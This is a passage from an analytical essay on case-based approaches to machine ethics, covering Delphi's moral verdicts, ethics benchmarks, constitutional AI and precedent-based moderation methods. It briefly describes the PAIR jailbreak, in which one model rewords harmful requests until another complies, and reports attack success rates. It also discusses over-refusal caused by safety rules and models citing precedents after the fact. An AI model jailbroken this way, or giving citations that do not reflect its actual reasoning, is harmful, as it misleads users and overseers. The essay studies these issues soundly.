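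| a friend's | okay | rude |

No set of fixed weights can produce this table, because working hours must count against ignoring a call from the boss but in favour of ignoring one from a friend. Guarini's examples contained no such reversal, which was the main weakness of his case against Dancy. Delphi's answers fit Dancy's holism, at least for phone calls. McKeever and Ridge could reply that a short general principle covers all four answers, namely that each part of the day has people whose calls you should take.

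The researchers chose these examples for display, so they show what Delphi could do and not how often it did it.

### Details that should not have mattered

Delphi's verdicts also changed with details that should have made no difference. It classified practising the drums as okay at 12:00 or 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Torturing a cat was labelled cruel if done "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it". Delphi correctly classified killing a cute bear as wrong but misclassified killing an ugly one. It labelled genocide wrong, but okay if it created jobs.

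Jiang and colleagues explain the last answer by the contexts in which phrases usually appear. Creating jobs usually accompanies good actions, so the phrase made the verdict more favourable even when attached to genocide. This is a new form of the problem of relevant similarity. In the network's similarity space, job creation had brought a genocide closer to a new factory than to a massacre. The training procedure does not require the network to give the same answer to two descriptions of the same act, or to explain what distinguishes two cases when its answers differ.

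Fitzgerald's contrast cases showed the same weakness in another classifier. A classifier can have this weakness and still score high on held-out cases, because those cases come from the same writers as the training cases and seldom include two versions that differ in one important word.

One of the weaker complaints about Delphi appears in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, which lists Delphi's answers about spending on Christmas presents for one's own children. Spending $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were both okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The Council suggests that poorer families may find these opinions skewed in favour of the rich, and "okay" is certainly a strange verdict on $15 million. But the verdicts at least get stricter as the sum rises, unlike those about the drums.

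### Bias and narrow experience

The Norm Bank's crowdworkers were mainly educated white Americans, according to the 2025 version. Delphi classed greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

To measure social bias in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues combined each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, making 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and with 6.1 per cent of those about groups such as poor, homeless or wealthy people. It made no errors about gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall error rate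 fell to 0.2 per cent, perhaps because the original wording can also be read as describing how people actually live.

Every statement in this test has the same correct answer, so a program that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the low overall rate. Visitors to Delphi's website got worse answers by asking their own questions. According to Carnegie Council, it was fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal pronouncements from Delphi.

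Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from the website, many about race, gender or other identities, and trained an improved version, Delphi+, on the results. This cut the error rate from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

The other remedy brought back principles. A hybrid system takes a description such as "mass genocide for greater good", rewords it, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each piece. It adds verdicts from hand-built versions of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Many of these verdicts conflict, so the system looks for the set that violates the fewest logical constraints, such as the requirement that two wordings of one act receive the same verdict. In this example, that set condemns the genocide. The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on morally charged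 questions that people had used to provoke errors from Delphi, and 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi alone, the hybrid also shows users which verdicts conflicted.

### A survey or an adviser

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat et al., 2021), an early response to Delphi, argues that training a morality model on crowd judgments, with no ethical framework, rests on a category error and can do social harm. The labels describe what some people think of an act, but an answer such as "It's wrong" is a verdict on the act itself, and a person who asks Delphi a question may well take the answer as advice.

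Jiang and colleagues reply that people can describe moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and people don't generally take its reports as instructions on how to live. Jiang and colleagues also oppose using Delphi to make real decisions and warn users that its outputs are for research.

The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey reports what share of people gave each answer, so the reader can see the minority, whereas Delphi's text answer was just "it's rude". A survey also covers only questions that people were asked, while Delphi gave verdicts in the same confident form on acts that no crowdworker had ever considered. The website's history also weakens the comparison, since Carnegie Council recalls that Delphi's makers first billed it as a "moral machine" and added a disclaimer within days of its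 release.

Jiang and colleagues seem to have accepted part of the criticism. In their earlier text, they report that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In the journal version, they use the same figure for how often its predictions match crowdworkers' labels, and in the abstract they describe a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. They also admit that some of their choices were prescriptive, such as using the Universal Declaration as a standard.

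Talat and colleagues also objected that conflicting judgments are normal in a description of opinion but cannot be combined into a moral standard. Jiang and colleagues answer, correctly, that reflective equilibrium also begins with conflicting intuitions. But someone who seeks reflective equilibrium notices the conflict and revises one of the judgments. Delphi has no such step, and neither did Guarini's network. In Delphi+, people made the corrections.

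### Exceptions to rules

Rules with justified exceptions are a harder test, because a good judge must accept some excuses and reject others. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Jiang and colleagues as saying that Delphi struggled with potentially unlawful acts. Being in a hurry, for example, should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might. Many people would also excuse someone who stole money to feed hungry children. A classifier that either condemns every description containing "red light" or accepts every excuse will get one of the two red-light cases wrong.

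*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, a set of questions for exploring how well language models account for people's judgments of when someone may break a rule. The models it tested are several generations old, so their scores don't show how a 2026 model would do.

Running the old questions on a new model would not settle the matter either. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available ethics benchmarks, so a model that correctly answers a published question about a red light may have learned the answer in training. A convincing test would need new cases, each written in three versions: one with a good excuse, one with a bad excuse, and one with the good excuse reworded. Some researchers have started to generate new dilemmas at the time of the test, which Snoswell and colleagues find encouraging. They are discouraged by the results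 so far on whether models judge similar cases alike, but the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024.

### What ready-made scenarios leave out

A survey by Snoswell and colleagues, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, covered 69 papers. Almost all of them used morally packaged scenarios, in which the relevant features were already picked out, and 66 used a fixed set of cases. About half asked for a justification as well as a verdict, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, but none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

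The scenario "running the blender at 5am" includes the time because the time makes the act rude, so anyone who reads it already has the morally relevant fact. For a man making his breakfast, the whole moral problem is to notice that the early hour and the thin wall make the noise matter. Once he has noticed, the verdict is easy. Snoswell and colleagues estimate that 99 per cent of the work is already done in ready-made scenarios, and that the model is tested only on the last 1 per cent.

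A third of the papers examined whether models could weigh morally relevant features. But weighing features they are given is a different skill from finding them, and only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search. A good adviser would often ask a question, such as whether the neighbours are away, before giving a verdict, but only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. The clearest example was ClarifyDelphi (2023).

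Some direct evidence suggests that this gap inflates the models' scores. Kilov and colleagues found in 2025 that language models generally did better than non-experts on the usual kind of vignette, but several did significantly worse than people on vignettes that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may no longer reflect what models can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust scores from tidy scenarios.

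Delphi's cases are even shorter than the bioethics cases that Arras criticized. But longer cases would not be enough if their writers still chose every detail for its bearing on the verdict.

### The missing answer key

Three quarters of the papers in the survey scored models by comparing their answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' verdicts. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical, and that existing attempts assume without argument that moral questions have objectively correct answers.

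LaCroix and Luccioni are especially critical of tests based on philosophers' dilemmas. In one dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, you can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. A utilitarian would act in both cases, and a Kantian would at least refuse to push. Philosophers invented these cases to bring out these disagreements, so it is odd to mark a machine's answers as right or wrong. They would prefer researchers to talk about values and specify whose values they mean.

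This is a strong objection to a leaderboard of trolley problems. It is weaker against ETHICS, which left out divisive cases, and against Delphi's 92.8 per cent, if that figure measures only agreement with a particular group of Americans. We also don't need a theory of moral truth to say that Delphi was wrong about genocide and jobs. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most complex moral problems have a single right answer, but they make an exception for extreme cases.

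They add that combining many people's judgments can produce a standard that makes no sense. Suppose three crowdworkers consider the woman who promised to help her friend move but now wants to drive her sister to hospital. All three agree that only an urgent illness could excuse her.

| | Is the illness urgent? | Would an urgent illness excuse her? | May she go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker 1 | yes | yes | yes |
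| Crowdworker 2 | yes | no | no |
| Crowdworker 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers contradict one another even though each person's answers are consistent. The majority answers are that the illness is urgent, that an urgent illness would excuse her, and that she may not go. A classifier with 100 per cent accuracy on these three labels would therefore give contradictory answers.

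Snoswell and colleagues therefore suggest testing whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This test would catch the verdict on the ugly bear without requiring a predetermined correct answer for every case. But "similar" has to mean alike in relevant respects, so whoever runs the test must still decide which differences matter.

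### Whether the classifiers help particularists

Delphi at first seems a better example for particularists than Guarini's network. It covers much more of ordinary moral life, it has no written rules, and in its answers about phone calls the same feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another. Its makers contrast their method with attempts to program a few general principles.

Delphi's training data makes it weak evidence that people can learn morality without principles. Social Chemistry supplied 87 per cent of that data, the Norm Bank, and its crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am", for example, is a judgment about a type of act rather than a particular case. The underlying language model had also learned from text in which people state moral principles, and it needed only about 1,400 labelled examples to do most of what Delphi does.

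Averaging people's judgments can also discard the insight of Dancy's competent judge, who sees what matters in the case at hand, perhaps when others miss it. In a majority vote, one crowdworker who notices something important loses to two who don't. The vote preserves the moral opinions that many people share, which are probably the ones that general rules describe best. Jiang and colleagues trace their method to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgments, find the patterns in them and state those patterns as general principles. Delphi carries out the first two steps but does not state the patterns as principles.

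These results support the pattern objection a little. Delphi could not have succeeded on new examples unless the crowd's verdicts had a pattern, but we can't tell from its 11 billion weights how long a statement of that pattern would have to be. Guarini could look for short standards in a network of 57 units. Doing the same for Delphi would require writing a manageable list of standards and checking how closely it reproduced the network's answers. If the list matched the sensible verdicts and failed only on the drums and the ugly bear, the generalist would have the better explanation of both kinds of verdict.

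## Using precedents to guide language models

Delphi gave verdicts on acts that people described to it. A general-purpose language model also writes code, drafts letters and gives advice, so its developer has to decide how it should respond to dangerous or contentious requests. One approach is to write a list of principles, often called a constitution. Caputo explains that in Anthropic's early version, one model picks whichever of two answers better fits the principles, and the developers use these choices to train the main model.

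A written principle still needs interpreting. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instructor who wants students to practise attacking a simple website he hosts himself. A model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would not help him, although the exercise may be harmless.

Anthropic's researchers also tried a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity. According to Caputo, the resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback. But the researchers acknowledged that the principle left the meaning of "good for humanity" to the model's interpretation, which presumably came from its training text and would probably vary by language and era. More specific principles gave them finer control, but those contain vague words too. *Statutory Construction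 and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model's interpretation of a principle may change with the principle's wording and the scenarios the model has seen, making its judgments inconsistent.

Courts face the same problem with statutes, and common law courts deal with it partly by following earlier decisions. In 2023 researchers at the University of Washington proposed that language models could also follow precedents.

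### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, replace the list of rules with past decisions. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieve the past cases whose embeddings are closest to that of the new case. The main experiments used 15.
2. Select the precedents. A person or a language model decides whether each retrieved case is similar enough to support the same decision, or differs in some critical way and so does not apply.
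3. Give the new case the most common decision among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, follow the nearest one.

Suppose a comment on a Reddit forum invites readers to join a chat server for a game. A volunteer looks through 15 old comments and selects five as precedents. Moderators had removed four of them, which were advertisements, and kept the fifth, which announced an event. The method therefore removes the new comment without anyone having to define advertising.

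Chen and Zhang tested the method on two tasks. One was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, with the moderators' actual decisions counted as correct. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The correct rating was the average given by people with similar experience, either those who had often seen toxic posts without being targets or those who had been targets too. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey site, and ran the same tasks with a version of GPT-4. The comparison groups saw written rules instead of cases. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with cases than with rules.

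| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen toxic posts, not a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

These are large gains, but the human tests were small, and the r/Coronavirus result comes from a single batch of ten comments. The comparison also favoured cases, because the precedents came from the same moderators and raters whose other decisions were used as the correct answers. In the toxicity task, both groups worked from one list of rules even though their ratings differed, so a participant could not have learned from the rules which group's standard to apply. The experiment is good evidence that a group's past decisions predict its next ones better than its published rules do, but weaker evidence that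 cases express a standard better than carefully written rules could.

After selecting precedents, the human participants also gave their own verdicts, which did not have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where the binding vote had beaten the rules, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from copying the selected cases' verdicts rather than from people judging better after reading them. The opposite result, which a casuist might have hoped for, appeared on r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones and the binding vote gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this forum's tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain the difference, but they did not have enough results to find out.

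The method always gives an answer, following the nearest of the 15 cases even if the volunteer decides that none applies. Under the reason model of precedent, the new case would instead count as one that earlier decisions leave open, and a moderator would probably want to see it.

### Case Repositories

Moderators produce judged cases as part of their work, but nobody had a comparable collection of decisions about how an AI should answer. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), funded by a grant from OpenAI, proposed a way to build one. Each case is a request to an AI, and the verdict is about which kinds of answer would be appropriate.

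They began with legal advice and collected 33 "seed" cases, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says that the company sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be. Lawyers then considered five kinds of answer:

- a warning that the request may break the content policy
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
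- general advice
- specific advice that cites relevant facts and laws
- a follow-up question

The lawyers discussed which answers were appropriate and what their choice depended on. For the game company, they said it depended on the company's location, the kind of data it collected, its terms of service, whether children played the games, and whether the advertisers also collected data. These dimensions are like HYPO's, except that nobody specified which answer each one favours.

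Next, GPT-4 rewrote the case along one dimension at a time. In one set of three variations, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Everything else is meant to stay the same, so if people prefer a different answer in the third version, the sharing is probably the reason. Guarini used contrast cases in much the same way.

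In the last stage, members of the public would rate how appropriate each answer was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same question. They could also correct the generated cases, for instance by removing nonsensical details.

Feng and colleagues collected the seed cases, held six online workshops with 20 legal experts and produced sample variations. They describe the public's task but report no ratings, and they were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments. They also left using the repository to guide a model for later work. In 2024, before he began collaborating with the team, Caputo wrote that nobody had yet used the approach to train or align a language model.

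The follow-up questions are a strength of this repository. Delphi had to give a verdict on whatever description it received, whereas a model could learn from a precedent here to ask the company's owner whether children play the games.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on principles

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares these two ways of guiding AI with two theories of law. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought judges should find the interpretations that fit existing law, then choose the one that shows that law in the best moral light. Caputo compares this with constitutions for AI, since both rely on abstract values such as justice and fairness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought judges should reason from case to case and avoid general theories as far as possible, which is closer to using a case repository.

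Sunstein favored reasoning from cases mainly because people who disagree about principles can often agree on an outcome. He calls these "incompletely theorized agreements". Toulmin said much the same of the National Commission. For example, most people might accept that a model should treat children differently from adults online without agreeing why. The idea is attractive for AI because people with very different moral views may use the same model.

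A model guided by precedents also has to handle cases beyond those on which people agreed. Suppose two people agree that a model should not help a 13-year-old boy get round a website's age check. One thinks the site is bad for children, and the other thinks parents should decide. If the boy's mother then asks for help with the same age check, the two will disagree, and their earlier agreement does not show what the model should do. Recording their reasons would reveal that the question is open, but it would also bring back the disagreement about principles that they had avoided by agreeing only on the case.

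Caputo also discusses relevant similarity, using an example from the philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A father takes off his hat on entering a church to show his son how to behave, but the boy cannot tell from this which features of the act to copy. Sunstein concedes that analogy depends on criteria it cannot supply, but replies that general principles constrain judges even less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld forced sterilization by appealing to the public welfare, and Sunstein thinks careful attention to all the relevant precedents would have restrained him. This is a good argument against very broad principles, but Holmes also used analogies in that opinion and still upheld sterilization.

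Caputo proposes combining principles with cases. People would choose principles, a language model would generate borderline cases for each, and people would then decide whether the principle applied. If people who had chosen different principles reached the same verdict on a case, the model would treat that verdict as settled. This seems better than either method alone, because the cases would clarify what words such as "fairness" mean and the principles would help extend the verdicts to new cases. Caputo calls for experiments to test the proposal.

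### Rules, examples and both

Jin and colleagues later ran experiments relevant to parts of this proposal, comparing a long set of safety rules with a short rule accompanied by illustrative cases. The short rule required little more than that answers reflect well on social norms and the law. They first put this guidance into the prompts of three models and tested the models with PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a harmful request until it gets an answer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

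| Model | No added guidance | Long rules | Short rule with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

The short rule with cases did better than the long rules for every model, but both LLaMA models resisted this attack best with no added guidance. The long rules also made all three models less helpful with safe requests. Jin and colleagues think the rules drew too much attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

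They then trained two of the models on 500 examples of reasoning about safety. For LLaMA-3-8B, the share of successful PAIR attacks fell from 44.4 per cent to 38.0 with reasoning based on detailed rules, and to 30.5 with reasoning based on the short rule and cases. For Deepthought-8B, the shares were almost the same after both kinds of training, at 79.9 and 78.6 per cent. Training with cases also kept the models more helpful than training with detailed rules did.

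Jin and colleagues conclude that illustrative cases are preferable to rigid lists of rules. Their experiments do not quite show this, because the models that received cases also received a much shorter rule, and no model received the short rule alone. Shortening the rules might have produced some or all of the improvement. The models were also small or old by 2026 standards.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used a better design to separate the effects of rules and precedents. It tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. When the task was to choose which policy a post had broken, the systems received written rules, the nearest precedents (usually five), or both. The main comparison added precedents to the rules but kept the list of possible answers the same,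 because precedents could otherwise have helped merely by reducing the number of rules to choose from.

Jev generally did better with precedents than without them. Laya's results were less consistent, and precedents often changed how many posts it flagged without making it better at telling violations from innocent posts. For example, a system that starts flagging 40 posts in every 100 instead of 20 will catch more violations, but may also flag many more innocent posts.

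*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which adding examples to a definition made almost no difference. The experiment measured how much of a criterion a model could recover from a message containing the criterion's name and definition. The average was 0.046 bits without examples and 0.048 bits with examples of what did and did not satisfy the criterion. Carefully chosen examples did no better than arbitrary ones with the same kind of label. The criteria included comic timing and news value, so the result may not apply to moral terms, but it is a reason not to assume that a few examples will make a vague definition precise.

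A model may also need instructions for using the cases. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?* (2026), McConomy, Bond and colleagues ran 360 trials in which three models identified risks in ten accounts of AI in the property business. All the models had the same library of 87 risk patterns, which were generalized from incidents rather than single cases. In one condition, the models had to check each pattern's conditions against quotations from the account, trace how the harm would occur, and list what made it more or less likely.

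With these steps, Grok found 83 per cent of an expert's top five risks, up from 53 per cent without them. When told only to think step by step, it found 57 per cent. GPT-4o found 50 per cent without the steps and 45 per cent with them, but the difference was not significant. DeepSeek R1 ran out of space before answering in the required form. The expert was also the lead author, although he had finalised his list before seeing any output. Case-style steps can therefore help a lot, but developers have to test them on each model.

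### Who judges the cases

Chen and Zhang let each group set its own standard, but in the Reddit task the moderators set it. The participants were forum users, and Chen and Zhang counted it as an error if one of them thought a comment should stay up when moderators had removed it. Their paper cites research showing that moderation decisions do not always match what users expect. Following precedent would make the moderators more consistent without giving users any more say.

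Feng and colleagues have experts name the dimensions and the public judge the cases. Caputo objects that this narrows the range of views before the public takes part, because nobody will vary a detail that the experts thought unimportant. He would let a language model explore the possible differences instead. But he also calls such models "majoritarian machines", since they tend to reproduce the most common view in their training data. A model might therefore overlook the same details as the majority. Letting the public add dimensions to the experts' list would be safer, and the editing stage in *Case Repositories* already gives them a way to do so.

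Different communities could also keep separate repositories, which Feng and colleagues regard as a strength of their approach. This suits a forum with its own moderators but is less useful for a general chatbot, whose users may belong to several communities or ask about people in another. Caputo suggests higher-order principles to protect minorities when the majority's verdicts on cases would go against them. Someone would have to choose these principles, though, and people may find it harder to agree on them than on the cases.

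If the public dislikes how a court extends its precedents, a legislature such as Congress can often pass a law to correct it. Caputo wants similar public oversight of how models extend their cases. Without it, people might approve every case in a repository and still have no say over a verdict that a model derived from those cases.

### Conflicting and mistaken precedents

Chen and Zhang settle conflicts by counting. This is simple, and anyone can check the result, but it favors whichever kind of case is most common in the store. Suppose moderators tolerated jokes about a disease for a year and then, after complaints, began to remove them. If a volunteer selects ten old decisions and two new ones, the method will keep the next joke. A moderator could fix this by giving recent decisions more weight or by withdrawing the old ones. The method treats a change of policy the same way as two mistakes,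 because it stores verdicts without reasons.

The method also treats past decisions as reliable, so if a forum stores the method's verdicts as new precedents, two wrong ones can outvote a correct one. A forum could store only verdicts that a person has reviewed, but McConomy and colleagues report that this may not be enough. In a related study, an expert corrected a system over several rounds, and by the second round the most common error was overcorrection, in which the expert and the system each adjusted too far in response to the other.

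An administrator can delete a bad precedent from an external store, and it will not be used in the next decision, whereas a developer who has trained a model on cases, as Jin and colleagues did, may have to retrain the model to remove the precedent's influence.

### Precedents cited but not used

A model might reach a verdict first and then cite whichever precedent supports it. Human judges can do this too, but a model can produce a plausible citation for almost any answer, and the citation may lead readers to trust the answer more.

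Chen and Zhang's method partly prevents this, because a fixed rule determines the verdict from the selected cases. But their prompt shows the language model one old comment at a time, together with the moderator's decision, and asks whether that comment is relevant to the new one. A model that already favours removal could therefore select the removed comments and reject the others. Hiding the old decisions until the model had made its selection would make this harder.

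Jin and colleagues scored only the final answers, so the results do not show whether the models used the cases as their reasoning suggested. McConomy and colleagues required a quotation for every condition, which lets a reader check that the evidence exists. But a model can find accurate quotations for a conclusion it reached another way.

Precedents may also improve a model's accuracy without the model relying on their verdicts. Mazzoni and Failla cite research in which examples remained useful to language models even after some of their labels had been corrupted, because examples also provide information about the kind of input and the possible answers. A more direct test is to reverse the verdict of the cited precedent and run the case again. If the model still gives the same answer and cites the same precedent in support, it was probably not relying on that verdict. If the answer changes,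 the verdict had some influence, though the model may have copied it without checking whether the two cases were alike in relevant respects.
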